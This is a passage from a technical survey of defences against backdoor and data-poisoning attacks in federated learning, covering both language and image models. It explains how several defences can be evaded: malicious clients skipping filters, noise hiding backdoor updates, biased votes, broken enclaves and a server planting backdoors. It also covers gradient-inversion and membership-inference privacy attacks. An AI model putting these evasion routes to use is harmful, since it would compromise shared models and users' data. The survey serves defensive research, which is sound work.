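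A malicious client could keep its poisoned examples and send a false centre. One false centre among 25 would have little influence, but the client's poisoned update would still enter the average. *ProtegoFed* relies on a separate server-side defence to handle such clients, and reports that the two defences work well together.

### Filtering text by its wording

Clients can also look for poison in the text itself, without using the model. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026), published in the journal *Electronics*, describes a three-stage filter for text classifiers.

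The first stage calculates the Flesch Reading Ease of each text, a standard readability score:

$$\mathrm{FRE}=206.835-1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}-84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

A lower score means a harder text. The client removes texts that score far below its own average, for example by more than two standard deviations.

The second stage counts words, leaving out common ones such as articles, and looks for any that are unusually frequent. In 60% of cases, the client alters the text around such a word, using a synonym if possible and otherwise inserting or deleting words at random. The third stage counts sequences of words in the same way, ranks texts by how many unusually frequent sequences they contain, and removes those with the most, up to a default limit of 10% of the data.

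The tests used five datasets, including film and restaurant reviews, and ten clients, four of which trained in each round. When the triggers were rare words, the three stages together lowered the attack success rate by more than 70% on every dataset and by more than 90% on two. Accuracy changed little and sometimes improved.

The filter did much worse when the trigger was a biblical style of writing. Readability and word counts together lowered attack success by a little over 20% on some datasets and more than 35% on the best two, while counting sequences alone barely helped on several. A change of style affects the whole text without repeating any particular phrase. ProtegoFed handled the same kind of trigger easily because it examines how examples change the model instead of how they are worded.

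On its own, the readability stage reportedly lowered the success of rare-word attacks by more than 80% on three datasets, because inserted words make a text less natural. This result is hard to explain, since the formula measures only the length of sentences and words. A sentence with 20 words and 28 syllables scores 68.1. Adding the trigger "cf", counted as one syllable, raises the score to 68.7, while adding "I watch this 3D movie" to the original sentence lowers it to about 63. Neither change would make an ordinary text stand out.

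The combinations also gave unexpected results. On the SST-2 film reviews, using word counts alone lowered the success of rare-word attacks by more than 80%, but with the readability stage added, the reduction was only about 50%. An extra filter should not help the attacker, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of these results.

The fixed limits could also leave enough triggers intact to create a backdoor. If 10% of a client's texts contain a trigger word and the second stage alters 60% of those texts, 4% of the client's texts still have an intact trigger. That would have been enough for a backdoor to appear in ProtegoFed's tests, although those used much larger models.

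Clients using the filter send the server only their ordinary updates, so it works with secure aggregation. The paper presents the filter as a defence against malicious clients, but provides no protected environment to make them use it. An attacker who controls a client can switch the filter off, and running it on the other clients' clean texts would not remove the backdoor. The filter is useful only where the attacker can add texts to a client's data without controlling how the client trains.

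## What client reports reveal and how they can be protected

Even if a defence sends the server only ordinary updates, those updates can reveal a good deal about the client data used to compute them. The privacy of a client-side defence depends on what the updates reveal, what any extra reports, such as rankings or votes, reveal beyond that, and who can read them.

### What an ordinary update gives away

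Model updates can reveal private information about clients' data. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya et al., 2025) lists gradient leakage and membership inference among the known threats, although it also states that model updates "do not reflect private or personal information about the users". That claim is true only in the sense that an update is not a copy of the data.

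Attackers can try to infer different things from a client's update. In membership inference, they try to find out whether the client trained on a particular record. In property inference, they look for facts about the whole dataset, such as the share of patients with a certain diagnosis. In reconstruction, they try to recover the training examples themselves.

Reconstruction is easiest to follow in a network whose first layer is fully connected, so that each neuron in it receives the whole image x. If the image activates a neuron, the gradient for the neuron's weights is c·x and the gradient for its bias is c, where c measures how much the loss depends on that neuron. The server divides one by the other, and c cancels out:

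$$\frac{c\,x}{c}=x$$

If two images activate the same neuron, dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives a mixture of the two. Suppose a pixel is 0.5 in the first image and 0.8 in the second, with c equal to 0.2 and 0.1. The weight gradient for that pixel is 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.18 and the bias gradient is 0.3, which gives 0.6, wrong for both images. But if some other neuron responded only to the first image, the server has already recovered that image. It can compute the image's contribution on its own copy of the model and subtract it. That leaves 0.08 and 0.1, which gives the correct value of 0.8 for the second image.

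In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) repeat this subtraction until no neuron yields a new image. A server that followed the protocol and inspected one update recovered 94 to 100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128, along with their labels. The attack requires a fully connected first layer and a client that sends the gradient of a single batch, and these tests used a model that still had its random starting weights. Most tests of backdoor defences use convolutional networks and several passes over the local data, so the result does not directly apply to them.

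With other networks, the attacker usually has to search. It starts from random noise and adjusts its guess x until the guess would produce nearly the same gradient as the client's, g*:

$$\hat{x}=\arg\min_x\; d\big(\nabla_\theta\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y),\;g^{*}\big)$$

where d is a measure of distance. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tried this on modern image classifiers and object detectors. They made it easy for the attacker, with one image per update, a known label and images chosen because they seemed vulnerable. Of five ImageNet classifiers in their standard form, only one (Swin-T) gave up a partly recognisable image, and adding a second image to the batch reduced the result to noise. All three object detectors resisted when clients trained them in the normal way. Valadi and colleagues conclude that this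 kind of reconstruction is improbable in modern vision systems.

The two results are compatible because they concern very different networks. The second is less reassuring for backdoor defences than it sounds, because Valadi and colleagues tested one image per setting and left out attackers who have a generative model trained on similar pictures. They also warn that common medical imaging set-ups, which use small convolutional networks and low-resolution images, resemble the ones they found vulnerable. Tests of backdoor defences typically use small networks and tiny images too.

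The evidence is less reassuring for other kinds of data. According to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), the gradients of language models may expose sensitive text. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered a complete batch of 64 tabular sensor records. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot project in which two healthcare providers used tabular data to train a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The Swedish data protection authority concluded in 2023 that the local models might contain sensitive information that another participant could extract, and the providers did not extend the project. Swedish policy has since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that someone assesses the specific risks.

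It is much easier to infer properties of a client's data from its update than to reconstruct whole examples. In the bias check of Wilkerson and colleagues, the server inspects only ten biases, but these depend directly on how many examples of each class the client has. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, the model gives each class an average probability of 10%, and one training step raises the bias for one class by 0.02. Dividing by the learning rate gives 0.2, so the class's share of the client's data is 20 percentage points above 10%, or 30%. The estimate is rougher after several training steps, but even a rough estimate is sensitive if the classes are diagnoses. The server also receives the full updates, because it has to average them.

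Batch normalisation, a common component of image networks such as ResNets, causes a similar leak. It keeps a running average of each channel's values, and clients often send these averages along with the weights. With the usual settings, the new running average is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the client's latest batch average. The server sent out the old running average, so it can calculate the batch average. If the running average went from 0.50 to 0.52, the batch average was 10 × 0.52 − 9 × 0.50 = 0.70. Valadi and colleagues use this calculation to strengthen their attack. The rankings in Wu and colleagues' pruning vote are meant to hide average activations, but in a network with batch normalisation the ordinary update may contain very similar averages.

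Membership inference works best when a model has memorised its training data. In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a contest on genetic data in which four clients trained models to predict the seed colour of soybeans. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (Bertoli, 2026) describes the winning attack on models without added protection. The attacker played a server that colluded with one client and could query every client's model. For each of 73 records, the attacker had to identify which client, if any, had trained on it. The attack was right 53% of the time, compared with about 26% for guessing.

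Bertoli acknowledges that the contest favoured the attacker. The clients had few records, each with 125,767 gene variants, and trained for 100 passes, so the models memorised a lot. But the attack did not require much expertise. NIST's *Genomic Data PETs Testbed & Dioptra Webinar* (2026) describes a contestant who built a highly successful attack with the help of GPT-4o, a general-purpose chatbot from 2024.

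An attacker who sees many rounds can do even better. *United We Defend* (2026) tests seven attacks that track a record through training. One measures how quickly the model's loss on the record falls, because the loss tends to fall faster if a client is training on that record. Some of these attacks need only the information an ordinary client receives.

### Hiding updates also hides attackers

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the updates without seeing any single one. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two updates are 3 and 5 and the secret number is 70, the clients send 73 and −65. The server cannot tell what either update was, but it can add the two numbers to get the correct sum, 8.

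A server that knows only the sum of the clients' updates lacks most of what a detector needs. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) points out that such a server can still calculate an average but not a median or a trimmed mean, and that it can't check whether an individual update is legitimate. The bias check of Wilkerson and colleagues, server-side FedDefender and FedSurrogate don't work in this setting either. Defences that examine only the global model or change the clients' own training still work, which is a considerable advantage of client-side defence. They include BaFFLe, FL-WBC, FLIP and client-side patching.

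Secure aggregation also offers limited protection, because the sum can itself reveal client data. If ten clients each send the gradient of a batch of 12 images, the sum is the gradient of a batch of 120. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's attack should work just as well on this sum, provided the conditions it requires are met. The server would recover the images but not know which client each came from.

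*When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) tests a related attack on question-answering language models, in which the server itself tries to plant a backdoor but has no data to do it with. Even under secure aggregation, the server could extract enough information from the summed gradients to construct poisoned training examples. The protocol also doesn't stop it from altering the final model. Stronger protocols make the server prove that it added the updates correctly, but they still take a lot of resources for models with billions of parameters. A malicious server could also ignore the votes in BaFFLe, so a client would have to check or patch its own copy.

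CrowdGuard does the opposite of secure aggregation by giving more parties access to each local model. With 20 clients in a round, each local model goes to the 19 other clients as well as the server, and up to nine of those clients may be malicious. Without further protection, each of them could run the attacks described above.

### How much a report can contain

The extra reports are tiny compared with the updates. One way to compare them is to count the bits, or yes-or-no answers, that each could contain at most. A ranking of 50 neurons is one of 50! possible orders, and a mask that marks 32 of 50 neurons for pruning is one of "50 choose 32" possible selections:

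$$\log_2(50!)\approx 214,\qquad \log_2\binom{50}{32}\approx 44$$

Without a fixed pruning rate, a mask could contain up to 50 bits. The table assumes 32 bits for every ordinary number.

| What leaves the device | Upper bound in bits | What the server needs |
|---|---|---|
| Average activations of 50 neurons | 1,600 | The sum over clients |
| Ranking of 50 neurons | 214 | The sum over clients |
| Mask for 50 neurons | 50 | The sum over clients |
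| Location of a possible trigger in a 32×32 image (FedBAP), as zeros and ones | 1,024 | The sum over clients |
| Vote on one global model (BaFFLe) | 1 | The sum over clients |
| Votes on 20 local models (CrowdGuard) | 20 | Each client's list |
| Ten final-layer biases (Wilkerson and colleagues) | 320 | Each client's values |
| Full update of the same network, ordinary or changed by the client's defence | 17.2 million | The sum over clients, for plain averaging |

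If the server already sees every client's update, the 214 bits in a ranking add little to what it can learn. But under secure aggregation, a ranking might be the only information the server can link to a particular client. The pruning vote needs only each neuron's average rank, or the number of clients voting to keep it, so clients could send their rankings and masks through secure aggregation too.

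The server could then no longer check that the reports are valid. A malicious client could rank the backdoor neuron 5,000th instead of 50th. With 100 clients, this alone would add about 50 to the neuron's average rank and save it from pruning. The protocol would need a way for clients to prove that their numbers are within the allowed range.

These upper bounds are a poor measure of harm. An uncompressed colour image of 32 by 32 pixels takes 24,576 bits, so a ranking cannot contain an arbitrary picture. But 33 bits are enough to single out one person among eight billion, and a single bit can reveal whether someone has a disease. A server could also run public images through the global model to see which neurons respond to which class. A client's ranking would then suggest which classes that client holds. If the clients are hospitals, the server might learn which conditions each one treats.

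Repeated reports can reveal more about a client's data than a single report. A hundred rankings could contain up to 21,400 bits, although rankings from similar models would largely contain the same information. Wu and colleagues limit this risk by holding the vote once, after training.

A dishonest server could learn much more from repeated votes by choosing the models that clients vote on. For example, it could send a model that makes errors only on one class and see whether the client votes against it. Thirty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish a billion possibilities, so even one-bit votes can be harmful if the server can keep asking for them.

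A ranking also has no formal privacy guarantee. Suppose two neurons have average activations of 0.500 and 0.501 over 1,000 images. If the client adds one image that activates the first neuron at 3 and the second at 0.5, the averages become about 0.5025 and 0.5010, and the neurons swap places in the ranking. Someone who knew the other 1,000 images could then tell from the ranking whether the client had used the added image. This would rarely be practical, but it shows that sending less information doesn't prove a limit on what anyone can learn about a single example.

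### What a protected processor area does and does not guarantee

CrowdGuard has to show every local model to other clients without letting them copy it, so it uses trusted execution environments. These have protected areas, called enclaves, that the rest of the computer, including its operating system, should be unable to read. Before sending data to an enclave, the sender can check the enclave's code by attestation. The processor signs a fingerprint of the code with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, and the sender compares that fingerprint with the one for the agreed code.

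Rieger and colleagues place enclaves on both sides:

1. Each client starts an enclave with the validation code and loads its own data into it.
2. The server checks the clients' enclaves by attestation, and the clients check the server's.
3. The clients train their local models, inside or outside an enclave, and send them encrypted to the server's enclave.
4. The server's enclave passes the models on to the clients' enclaves, which compare the hidden-layer outputs and return their votes.
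5. The server's enclave combines the votes, removes the suspicious models, averages the rest and releases only the new global model.

In step 2, the server's check ensures that a client's enclave will not leak other clients' models. The clients' check ensures that the server runs the agreed code and does not send them fake models to learn about their data, as in the example of the thirty questions. Because the server's owner cannot look inside its enclave, the design hides individual models from the owner, as secure aggregation would, while the code inside can still examine each one.

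However, an enclave cannot guarantee reliable votes, because it runs the right code on whatever data the client loads, and a malicious client can load mislabelled or invented images. The enclave would then calculate the vote correctly from false data, and attestation would not detect the problem. CrowdGuard therefore still needs an honest majority and a careful way of combining votes. Attestation of the validation code also doesn't show how a client trained its model.

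The design depends on the enclaves keeping data secret. Rieger and colleagues treat side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from timing or memory access, for example, as out of scope because countermeasures exist. They also exclude attacks that extract keys from the processor.

In 2025, researchers published several physical attacks on Intel and AMD enclaves that make this assumption harder to accept. They connected inexpensive hardware between the processor and its memory and observed or manipulated the encrypted traffic. Some of them obtained attestation keys, which a computer can use to pass off unprotected software as a genuine enclave. Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to prevent attacks that require physical access to the memory hardware.

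That answer may be reasonable for a cloud data centre with guards and locked racks. It is much less reassuring for CrowdGuard, because a malicious client may own the machine that is supposed to keep other clients' models secret from it. A single client that breaks its enclave could read every model in the round, since every client receives all of them. If each of the other 19 clients had a 1% chance of having broken its enclave, the chance that at least one could read a given model would be about 17%.

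A broken client enclave would mostly harm privacy, because the enclave never guaranteed that client's vote. It might also help an attacker indirectly by providing honest models to imitate. The harm to FL-PBM would be greater, since it relies on enclaves to make malicious clients clean their data. With a stolen attestation key, a malicious client could train on the poisoned images while pretending to have run the filter.

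Enclaves still make an attack considerably harder. An attacker has to open the machine and install special equipment, whereas without enclaves any participant could save the models to disk. This may well be enough for a few hospitals that have contracts with one another and control access to their server rooms, but it would be a poor basis for a system that anyone can join.

### Adding noise on the client's device

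Clients can also protect themselves by adding random noise before they send anything. If M is the random procedure that turns a dataset into an update, it satisfies differential privacy if

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

for every set of possible results S and any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example. A small ε means that the update would have looked much the same without that example. The small number δ allows for rare exceptions. To achieve this, the client limits the length of each example's gradient, adds the gradients up, and adds normally distributed noise in proportion to the limit.

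When the client adds the noise itself, it does not have to trust the server. People often call this local differential privacy, but strictly, that term requires the inequality to hold for any two datasets the client might have. This is a much stronger guarantee than the one used in the NIST contest, which protects one example at a time.

Leaving δ aside, seeing the update can multiply the odds that a record is in the client's dataset by at most e^ε. With ε = 1, a suspicion of 50% can rise to at most 73%. With ε = 10, it can rise to 99.995%. With ε = 200, the factor is about 10^86, so the guarantee gives no practical protection. If the client sends several protected reports, their values of ε add up in the worst case, so 50 rounds at ε = 0.2 each give a total ε of 10.

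Bertoli measured the noise's practical effect. The table shows the share of the 73 contest records that the attack assigned correctly. It then shows how many training records the attack found in the colluding client's model while wrongly flagging at most 3% of the others. This client's data were known. The last column comes from separate 50-round training runs.

| Noise | Correct assignments (guessing: about 26%) | Training records found, out of 13 | Model accuracy |
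|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 13 | About 93% |
| ε = 200 | 38% | 5 | 80–85% |
| ε = 10 | 25% | 0 | 16–47% |

A setting with no meaningful privacy guarantee still made the attack much less successful, but a setting that stopped the attack also stopped the model from learning. The noise may not explain the whole difference, because the protected models also used a different training algorithm and kind of normalisation. NIST reports that the models reached 70% accuracy only when ε was at least 5 on the soybean data and at least 20 on a dataset of dog breeds. This was training accuracy, which may be why it looks better than Bertoli's results. Genetic data are an especially hard case, with few individuals and a huge number of variables. A phone keyboard with millions of users could probably tolerate far more noise.

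The noise does not necessarily remove a backdoor. Suppose a model has a million weights, honest updates have a length of 1, and each honest client adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every weight. The noise vector has a length of about 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10, ten times that of the update. But its direction is random, so its component in any one direction is typically only about 0.01. After the server averages ten clients, nine of whom added noise, the component in the direction of the backdoor is typically about 0.003. Noise large enough to cancel the backdoor reliably would damage the rest of the model first. This is consistent with the tests in *FL-WBC*, where adding noise to all weights gave poor results.

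The same noise can make attackers harder to detect. Every honest update in the example now has a length of about 10, so a malicious client can leave out the noise and send a backdoor update of length 10. That update passes a length check, but with ten clients in the round it is enough for complete model replacement. Comparing directions doesn't help much either, because the noise makes honest updates almost unrelated to one another. Several attackers who sent the same backdoor would stand out by their similarity, unless each added some noise of its own. Noise would probably make detection harder for CrowdGuard too, because it would change the hidden-layer outputs of all the honest models, including the one each client uses as its reference.

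Clients can apply noise to their reports instead of their updates, which works best for very short reports. In a method called randomised response, a client with a one-bit vote tells the truth with probability

$$p=\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

and otherwise gives the opposite answer. With ε = 1, it tells the truth 73% of the time. This satisfies the strict form of local differential privacy for that vote, and with 100 honest clients who agree, the majority would almost certainly still be right.

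But malicious clients would not randomise their votes. On average, 73 out of 100 honest votes would be right and 27 wrong, a margin of 46, while all 100 out of 100 malicious votes would favour the attacker. Attackers would therefore need only about 32% of the voters, instead of half, to win on average.

A mask for 50 neurons is much harder to protect in this way. To keep the total at ε = 1, the client can allocate only 0.02 to each neuron, so it would report each neuron's true value 50.5% of the time. Even if all clients were honest and agreed on a neuron, it would take about 40,000 of them for the majority to differ from chance by two standard deviations.

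## Computing time and communication

A client-side defence adds work to devices that are already training a model. The client may have to run its data through more models, train for longer, calculate statistics, send or receive more data, or wait for slower clients. Some methods require this once and others in every round. Thirty extra seconds per round add up to more than eight hours over 1,000 rounds, while a single thirty-second step after the last round adds very little to the total.

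### Counting the work

Running one image through a model is called a forward pass. During training, the client also works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight affects the loss, which takes roughly twice as long as the forward pass. Training on one image thus takes about as long as three forward passes. This rule of thumb allows a rough comparison of methods without published running times.

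In Molina-Coronado's IID tests, 60,000 images were split among 100 clients. Each client had 600 images and trained on them three times per round. By this rule, ordinary training takes such a client about as much computing as 5,400 forward passes per round (600 × 3 × 3). The examples below use this client unless otherwise stated.

### What it takes to check 20 models

Rieger and colleagues timed each step of CrowdGuard, in which every client tests all of the round's local models on its own data. They ran it on a server with an Intel Xeon processor and two Nvidia graphics cards. The table gives the average time in seconds, over ten runs, for one client to check 20 models.

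| Step | In an Intel SGX enclave | Processor, no enclave | Graphics card, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | 0.1 | – | – |
| Receiving the models | 4.0 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Forward passes | 19.7 | 10.5 | 4.8 |
| Distances between layer outputs | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Removing suspicious models | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Total | 29.5 | 18.1 | 12.8 |

(The discussion in the paper gives 25.5 seconds for the enclave, but its introduction and results table both give 29.5.)

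The enclave nearly doubles the time for the forward passes. A graphics card runs them about four times as fast as the enclave does, but the total falls only from 29.5 to 12.8 seconds, because the processor calculates the distances in all three cases. With a graphics card, receiving models and calculating distances take more than half the time, so a faster card would not help much.

Rieger and colleagues consider the delay acceptable because training takes much longer, but they don't report how long a round of training takes. A count of forward passes suggests that the two are similar. Each client has 2,560 images and runs them through the 20 local models and the global model, which makes 53,760 forward passes. It also trains on these images ten times, which costs about as much as 76,800. In general, if a client checks n models and trains on its data E times per round, the ratio is

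$$\frac{\text{forward passes for checking}}{\text{forward passes for training}}\approx\frac{n+1}{3E}$$

Checking 20 models would take 0.7 times as long as training with ten passes over the data, and 3.5 times as long as training with only two. A client that trains on a graphics card but checks models in an enclave on the processor would also spend more time checking than training. At the speeds in the table, ten passes of training would take about seven seconds on the graphics card, compared with 29.5 seconds for the check.

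Memory can also be a limit. The client has to hold 94,218 numbers per image, mostly hidden-layer outputs. At four bytes each, that is almost 1 GB for 2,560 images. The client could process the images in small batches, but would then have to keep all the models in memory or reload them for every batch. Newer SGX processors can provide this much protected memory, and the test server had reserved 128 GB.

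Rieger and colleagues suggest several ways to save time, including running calculations in parallel, using a faster programming language than Python, and using graphics cards with their own protected areas. A client could also test the models on a sample of its data. With 256 images instead of 2,560, the forward passes in the enclave should take about two seconds. But with ten classes, each class average would be based on only about 26 images and be less reliable.

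### From 20 clients to 100

If each of n clients checks all n models, the system performs n² checks per round. Twenty clients make 400 checks, and 100 clients make 10,000. (This counts each client's own model, which it runs only as a reference.)

The delay grows more slowly than the number of checks because the clients work at the same time. With 100 clients, and at about 1.5 seconds per model in the enclave, each client would need about two and a half minutes instead of half a minute, but the total computing time per round would rise from about ten minutes to about four hours.

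Traffic grows at the same rate as the checks. ResNet-18, a common image network, has about 11 million weights and takes up about 45 MB. In an ordinary round with 100 clients, the server sends 100 copies of the global model, or 4.5 GB. With CrowdGuard, it also has to send each client the other 99 local models, which adds about 446 GB. At 100 megabits per second, a client would need about six minutes to receive its share. With 20 clients, it would need just over a minute, which is much longer than the 4.0 seconds in the table. Rieger and colleagues used a lighter version of ResNet-18 and describe running the experiments on a single server, so their figure probably doesn't include the time to send models over a real network.

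BaFFLe avoids this growth because its clients test only global models. Ten validating clients each run their data through the new model and up to 21 earlier ones, for a total of at most 220 checks regardless of how many clients train. A client that has none of the earlier models would have to download nearly 1 GB if the model is a ResNet-18. Clients can store their measurements for later votes, but this helps only if the server selects them again soon.

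For fine-tuned language models, the bottleneck is computing time rather than communication. In the *ProtegoFed* tests, clients trained and sent only small additional weight matrices, while the original model stayed unchanged on every device. Sending these matrices to all other clients would take little bandwidth, but a client using CrowdGuard would still have to run its texts through 20 versions of a model with several billion weights.

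### Using fewer validating clients

The server can reduce the number of checks by choosing only some clients as validators. With 100 local models, using 20 validators instead of 100 cuts the number of checks from 10,000 to 2,000 and reduces traffic by the same proportion. Each validator still has to test all 100 models, so the round takes just as long. To shorten the round, the server would also have to divide the models among the validators. CrowdGuard uses the validator's own local model as a reference, so a client that did not train in the round would have to train a model just for the check.

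Rieger and colleagues propose a subset for systems in which some clients have no enclave, but warn that most of the validators may then be malicious. If M of 1,000 clients are malicious and the server picks 50 validators at random, the chance of a malicious majority is

$$P=\sum_{k=26}^{50}\frac{\binom{M}{k}\binom{1000-M}{50-k}}{\binom{1000}{50}}$$

The last column of the table assumes that the server draws new validators in each of 100 rounds.

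| Malicious clients | Malicious majority in one draw | At least one in 100 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.00002% | 0.002% |
| 30% | 0.07% | 7% |
| 40% | 5.3% | 99.6% |
| 45% | 19% | Almost 100% |

Fifty validators are plenty if 20% of the clients are malicious but far too few if 40% are, even though CrowdGuard is designed for any share below half. The table also leaves out ties, which already break the assumption of an honest majority. With ties included, a single draw has about a 9% chance of breaking that assumption when 40% of the clients are malicious.

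Using 200 validators would reduce the 5.3% risk to about 0.05%, but would take four times as much computation and communication. The server could also draw 50 validators once and keep them, so that the risk does not build up from round to round. But an unlucky draw would then affect all of training, and an attacker who found out which clients were validators would know which ones to compromise.

### Waiting for the slowest client

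In ordinary federated learning, the server waits once per round, for the slowest client to finish training. CrowdGuard adds a second wait, because nobody can start checking until all the local models have arrived. If a_i is the time client i needs to train and send its model, and v_j the time client j needs to receive and check the others, the round takes about

$$T=\max_i a_i+\max_j v_j$$

Suppose a round has two stages, and 19 clients need 30 seconds for each stage while one old machine needs two minutes. The round then takes four minutes instead of one. A client may also lose its connection. If each client has a 1% chance of disconnecting during a stage, at least one will disconnect in 18% of stages when there are 20 clients, and in 63% when there are 100.

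The usual remedy for delays is a time limit on training, which users can set in the benchmark by Dao and colleagues. A time limit can also hinder attackers. Dao and colleagues criticise the IBA attack because its malicious clients keep training their trigger generator until it works well enough, which could delay the entire round.

A time limit on votes is riskier. If 11 of 20 validators are honest and three of them answer too late, the nine malicious validators outnumber the eight remaining honest ones. Malicious clients can be on time by giving their enclaves just a few images to process. The server should therefore repeat or postpone a vote when too many answers are missing.

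### One-time repairs after training

The pruning vote of Wu and colleagues needs much less computation. Each client runs its images through the finished model once, which takes 600 forward passes in the running example, or about a ninth of the computation in one round of training. The client then sends 50 ranks or 50 zeros and ones. Wu and colleagues note that more clients can take part in this vote than in training.

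One exchange between the clients and the server is enough, unless the clients also have to measure accuracy for the server, which takes a second exchange. Testing all 50 possible cut-offs would take 50 passes over the data, but the client can avoid most of this work by storing the outputs of the last convolutional layer and recalculating only the layers after it.

Trying several pruning rates in the majority vote should add very little computation, because a client can derive the mask for any rate from the same average activations. The client could send the masks for 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% in one 250-bit message, so the server would need no extra rounds to collect them.

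Fine-tuning takes far more computation than the vote. It requires about ten rounds of ordinary training, or 54,000 forward passes for the client in the example, 90 times as many as measuring the activations. Each client also has to receive and send the model ten times.

Removing extreme weights is the step that takes the least computation. If the last convolutional layer has 50 neurons, each with 5×5 filters for 20 input channels, it contains 25,000 weights, and the server needs only a few operations for each. Processing one image takes 1.6 million multiplications in this layer alone if the layer's output is 8×8, so the accuracy checks account for nearly all the work. Lowering Δ from 5 to 0.5 in steps of 0.5 takes ten checks.

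### Trigger search and changed training

Client-side patching, which Molina-Coronado describes as lightweight, appears to require a lot of computation. The search in the earlier example took 1,800 steps. If the client uses all 60 images of a class in each step, that makes 108,000 forward passes through the model. Each also requires a backward pass to find out how to change the trigger. This takes about as much computation as the forward pass, since the client doesn't need to calculate changes to the weights. The search therefore takes about as much computation as 216,000 forward passes, which is 40 times as much as a round of training.

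With only ten images per step, the search would still take almost seven times as much computation as training. The model in these tests had only about 165,000 weights, so the search may well have taken little time. But the client repeats it in all 50 rounds, and the number of class pairs rises from 90 for ten classes to 9,900 for 100.

FLIP and FedBAP search for one trigger per target label, which means 10 or 100 searches, depending on the number of labels. FedBAP runs these searches only once, halfway through training. However, its clients then go through their data 12 times per round instead of twice, so each later round takes about six times as much training.

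Methods that train without looking for a trigger add much less computing time. For each weight in each batch, FL-WBC draws one random number, calculates one difference and makes one comparison. Training on a batch of 64 images uses each weight at least 64 times in the forward pass and about twice as often in the backward pass, so the defence should add only a few per cent to the computing time. The client must also store its previous training step, which takes as much memory as another copy of the model.

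LeadFL's penalty on second derivatives probably requires at least one more backward pass per batch, although this depends on how the client approximates the derivatives. In Fed-CBE, the client also runs each training example through one or more older local models. A normal training step takes about as much computation as three forward passes, so each older model adds about a third.

### Filtering data before training

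*ProtegoFed* reports how long its one-time filter took in a test with 100 rounds of training on the WebQA questions. The clients took 12.43 seconds to calculate and cluster the gradients, the server took 0.07 seconds to combine the results, and the final correction took 0.39 seconds. These steps made up about 1% of the total training time. Training with the filter took less time overall than training without it, because the filter left the clients with fewer examples to train on.

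ProtegoFed reduces computation and communication by examining a matrix of only 16,384 weights, so each client sends the server about 64 KB. It would have to process 131 million values per example in the model's input or output layer, where it also found fewer of the poisoned examples. The clustering time grows only slightly faster than the number of examples. For clients that join later, *ProtegoFed* counts only the time for the last two steps, which is less than half a second. But a new client must also calculate gradients for its own examples, which probably takes most of the 12.43 seconds.

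The image filter of Wehbi and colleagues doesn't need a neural network. Principal component analysis takes roughly 70 million multiplications for a class of 150 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. Ten classes take about 700 million, roughly as many as running one or two images through a ResNet-18. The enclave is likely to add more computing time than the filter. If training also has to run inside the enclave, to ensure that the client uses the filtered data, CrowdGuard's measurements suggest that it could take nearly twice as long as on the same processor outside the enclave, or four times as long as on a graphics card.

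### Why published times are hard to compare

Server-side defences can also be slow. *MARS* (2025) compares several of them on ResNet-18 with 20 clients per round. Plain averaging took 2.07 seconds, the MARS defence took less than 7 seconds, and DeepSight, which inspects each model in detail, took 101.69 seconds. CrowdGuard's 29.5 seconds for the same number of models isn't directly comparable with DeepSight's time, because the models and computers differ and CrowdGuard occupies 20 clients at once, while DeepSight runs only on the server.

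The same calculation can take very different amounts of time. Dao and colleagues report 0.35 seconds for plain averaging, a sixth of the time reported in *MARS*, but they appear to have measured it on a much smaller network for recognising handwriting. The seven other server-side rules in the same test took between 0.33 and 0.58 seconds.

Computing times also depend on the software. Dao and colleagues trained simulated clients in parallel and ran rounds with 100 clients more than seven times as fast as an earlier benchmark, so the same defence could look seven times faster in one paper than in another. Papers also time different steps. The times in *MARS* cover only the server's work, CrowdGuard's include receiving the models, and those in *ProtegoFed* exclude validation and testing.

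Comparing the time with and without the defence on the same machines, as *ProtegoFed* does, is more useful, but the ratio still depends on the settings. CrowdGuard's forward passes take 70% as long as training when clients train on their data ten times per round, but seven times as long when they train on it once.

### What suits servers and what suits phones

Rieger and colleagues designed CrowdGuard mainly for a small number of organisations with their own computing centres, such as hospitals. These organisations can have enclaves, graphics cards and fast connections, and usually the same ones take part in every round. For 20 hospitals that train once a night, an extra minute or two per round would hardly matter. ProtegoFed also suits organisations, since its clients need hardware that can fine-tune a language model.

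A phone has less memory and a slower connection, and takes part much less often. In the next-word prediction test of Dao and colleagues, the server selects 100 of 83,293 users per round, so each user takes part about once every 833 rounds on average. Methods that rely on a client's earlier results are much less useful when clients take part so rarely. A phone using Fed-CBE, for example, would have to learn from a local model that was hundreds of rounds old. Many phones have protected processor areas, but manufacturers restrict who can use them.

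FL-WBC suits phones better, because it needs no history beyond the current round and sends nothing extra. A pruning vote after training is also practical, because it takes only one pass over the data and a very short message. But a keyboard model that keeps learning would need a new vote before every release.

The table compares the computing time and communication that each method adds. "Measured" marks published running times, and "counted" marks estimates from operation counts. Estimates that depend on the amount of data use the running example.

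| Method | Time or work per client | Extra data per client | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdGuard, 20 clients | 29.5 s per round in an enclave (measured) | Receives 19 models, sends 20 votes | Enclaves on server and clients |
| BaFFLe | Up to 22 forward passes per image when selected to vote (counted) | Receives up to 22 models, sends one vote | Storage for earlier results |
| Pruning vote (Wu and colleagues) | One forward pass per image, once (counted) | Sends 50 ranks or 50 bits | Nothing special |
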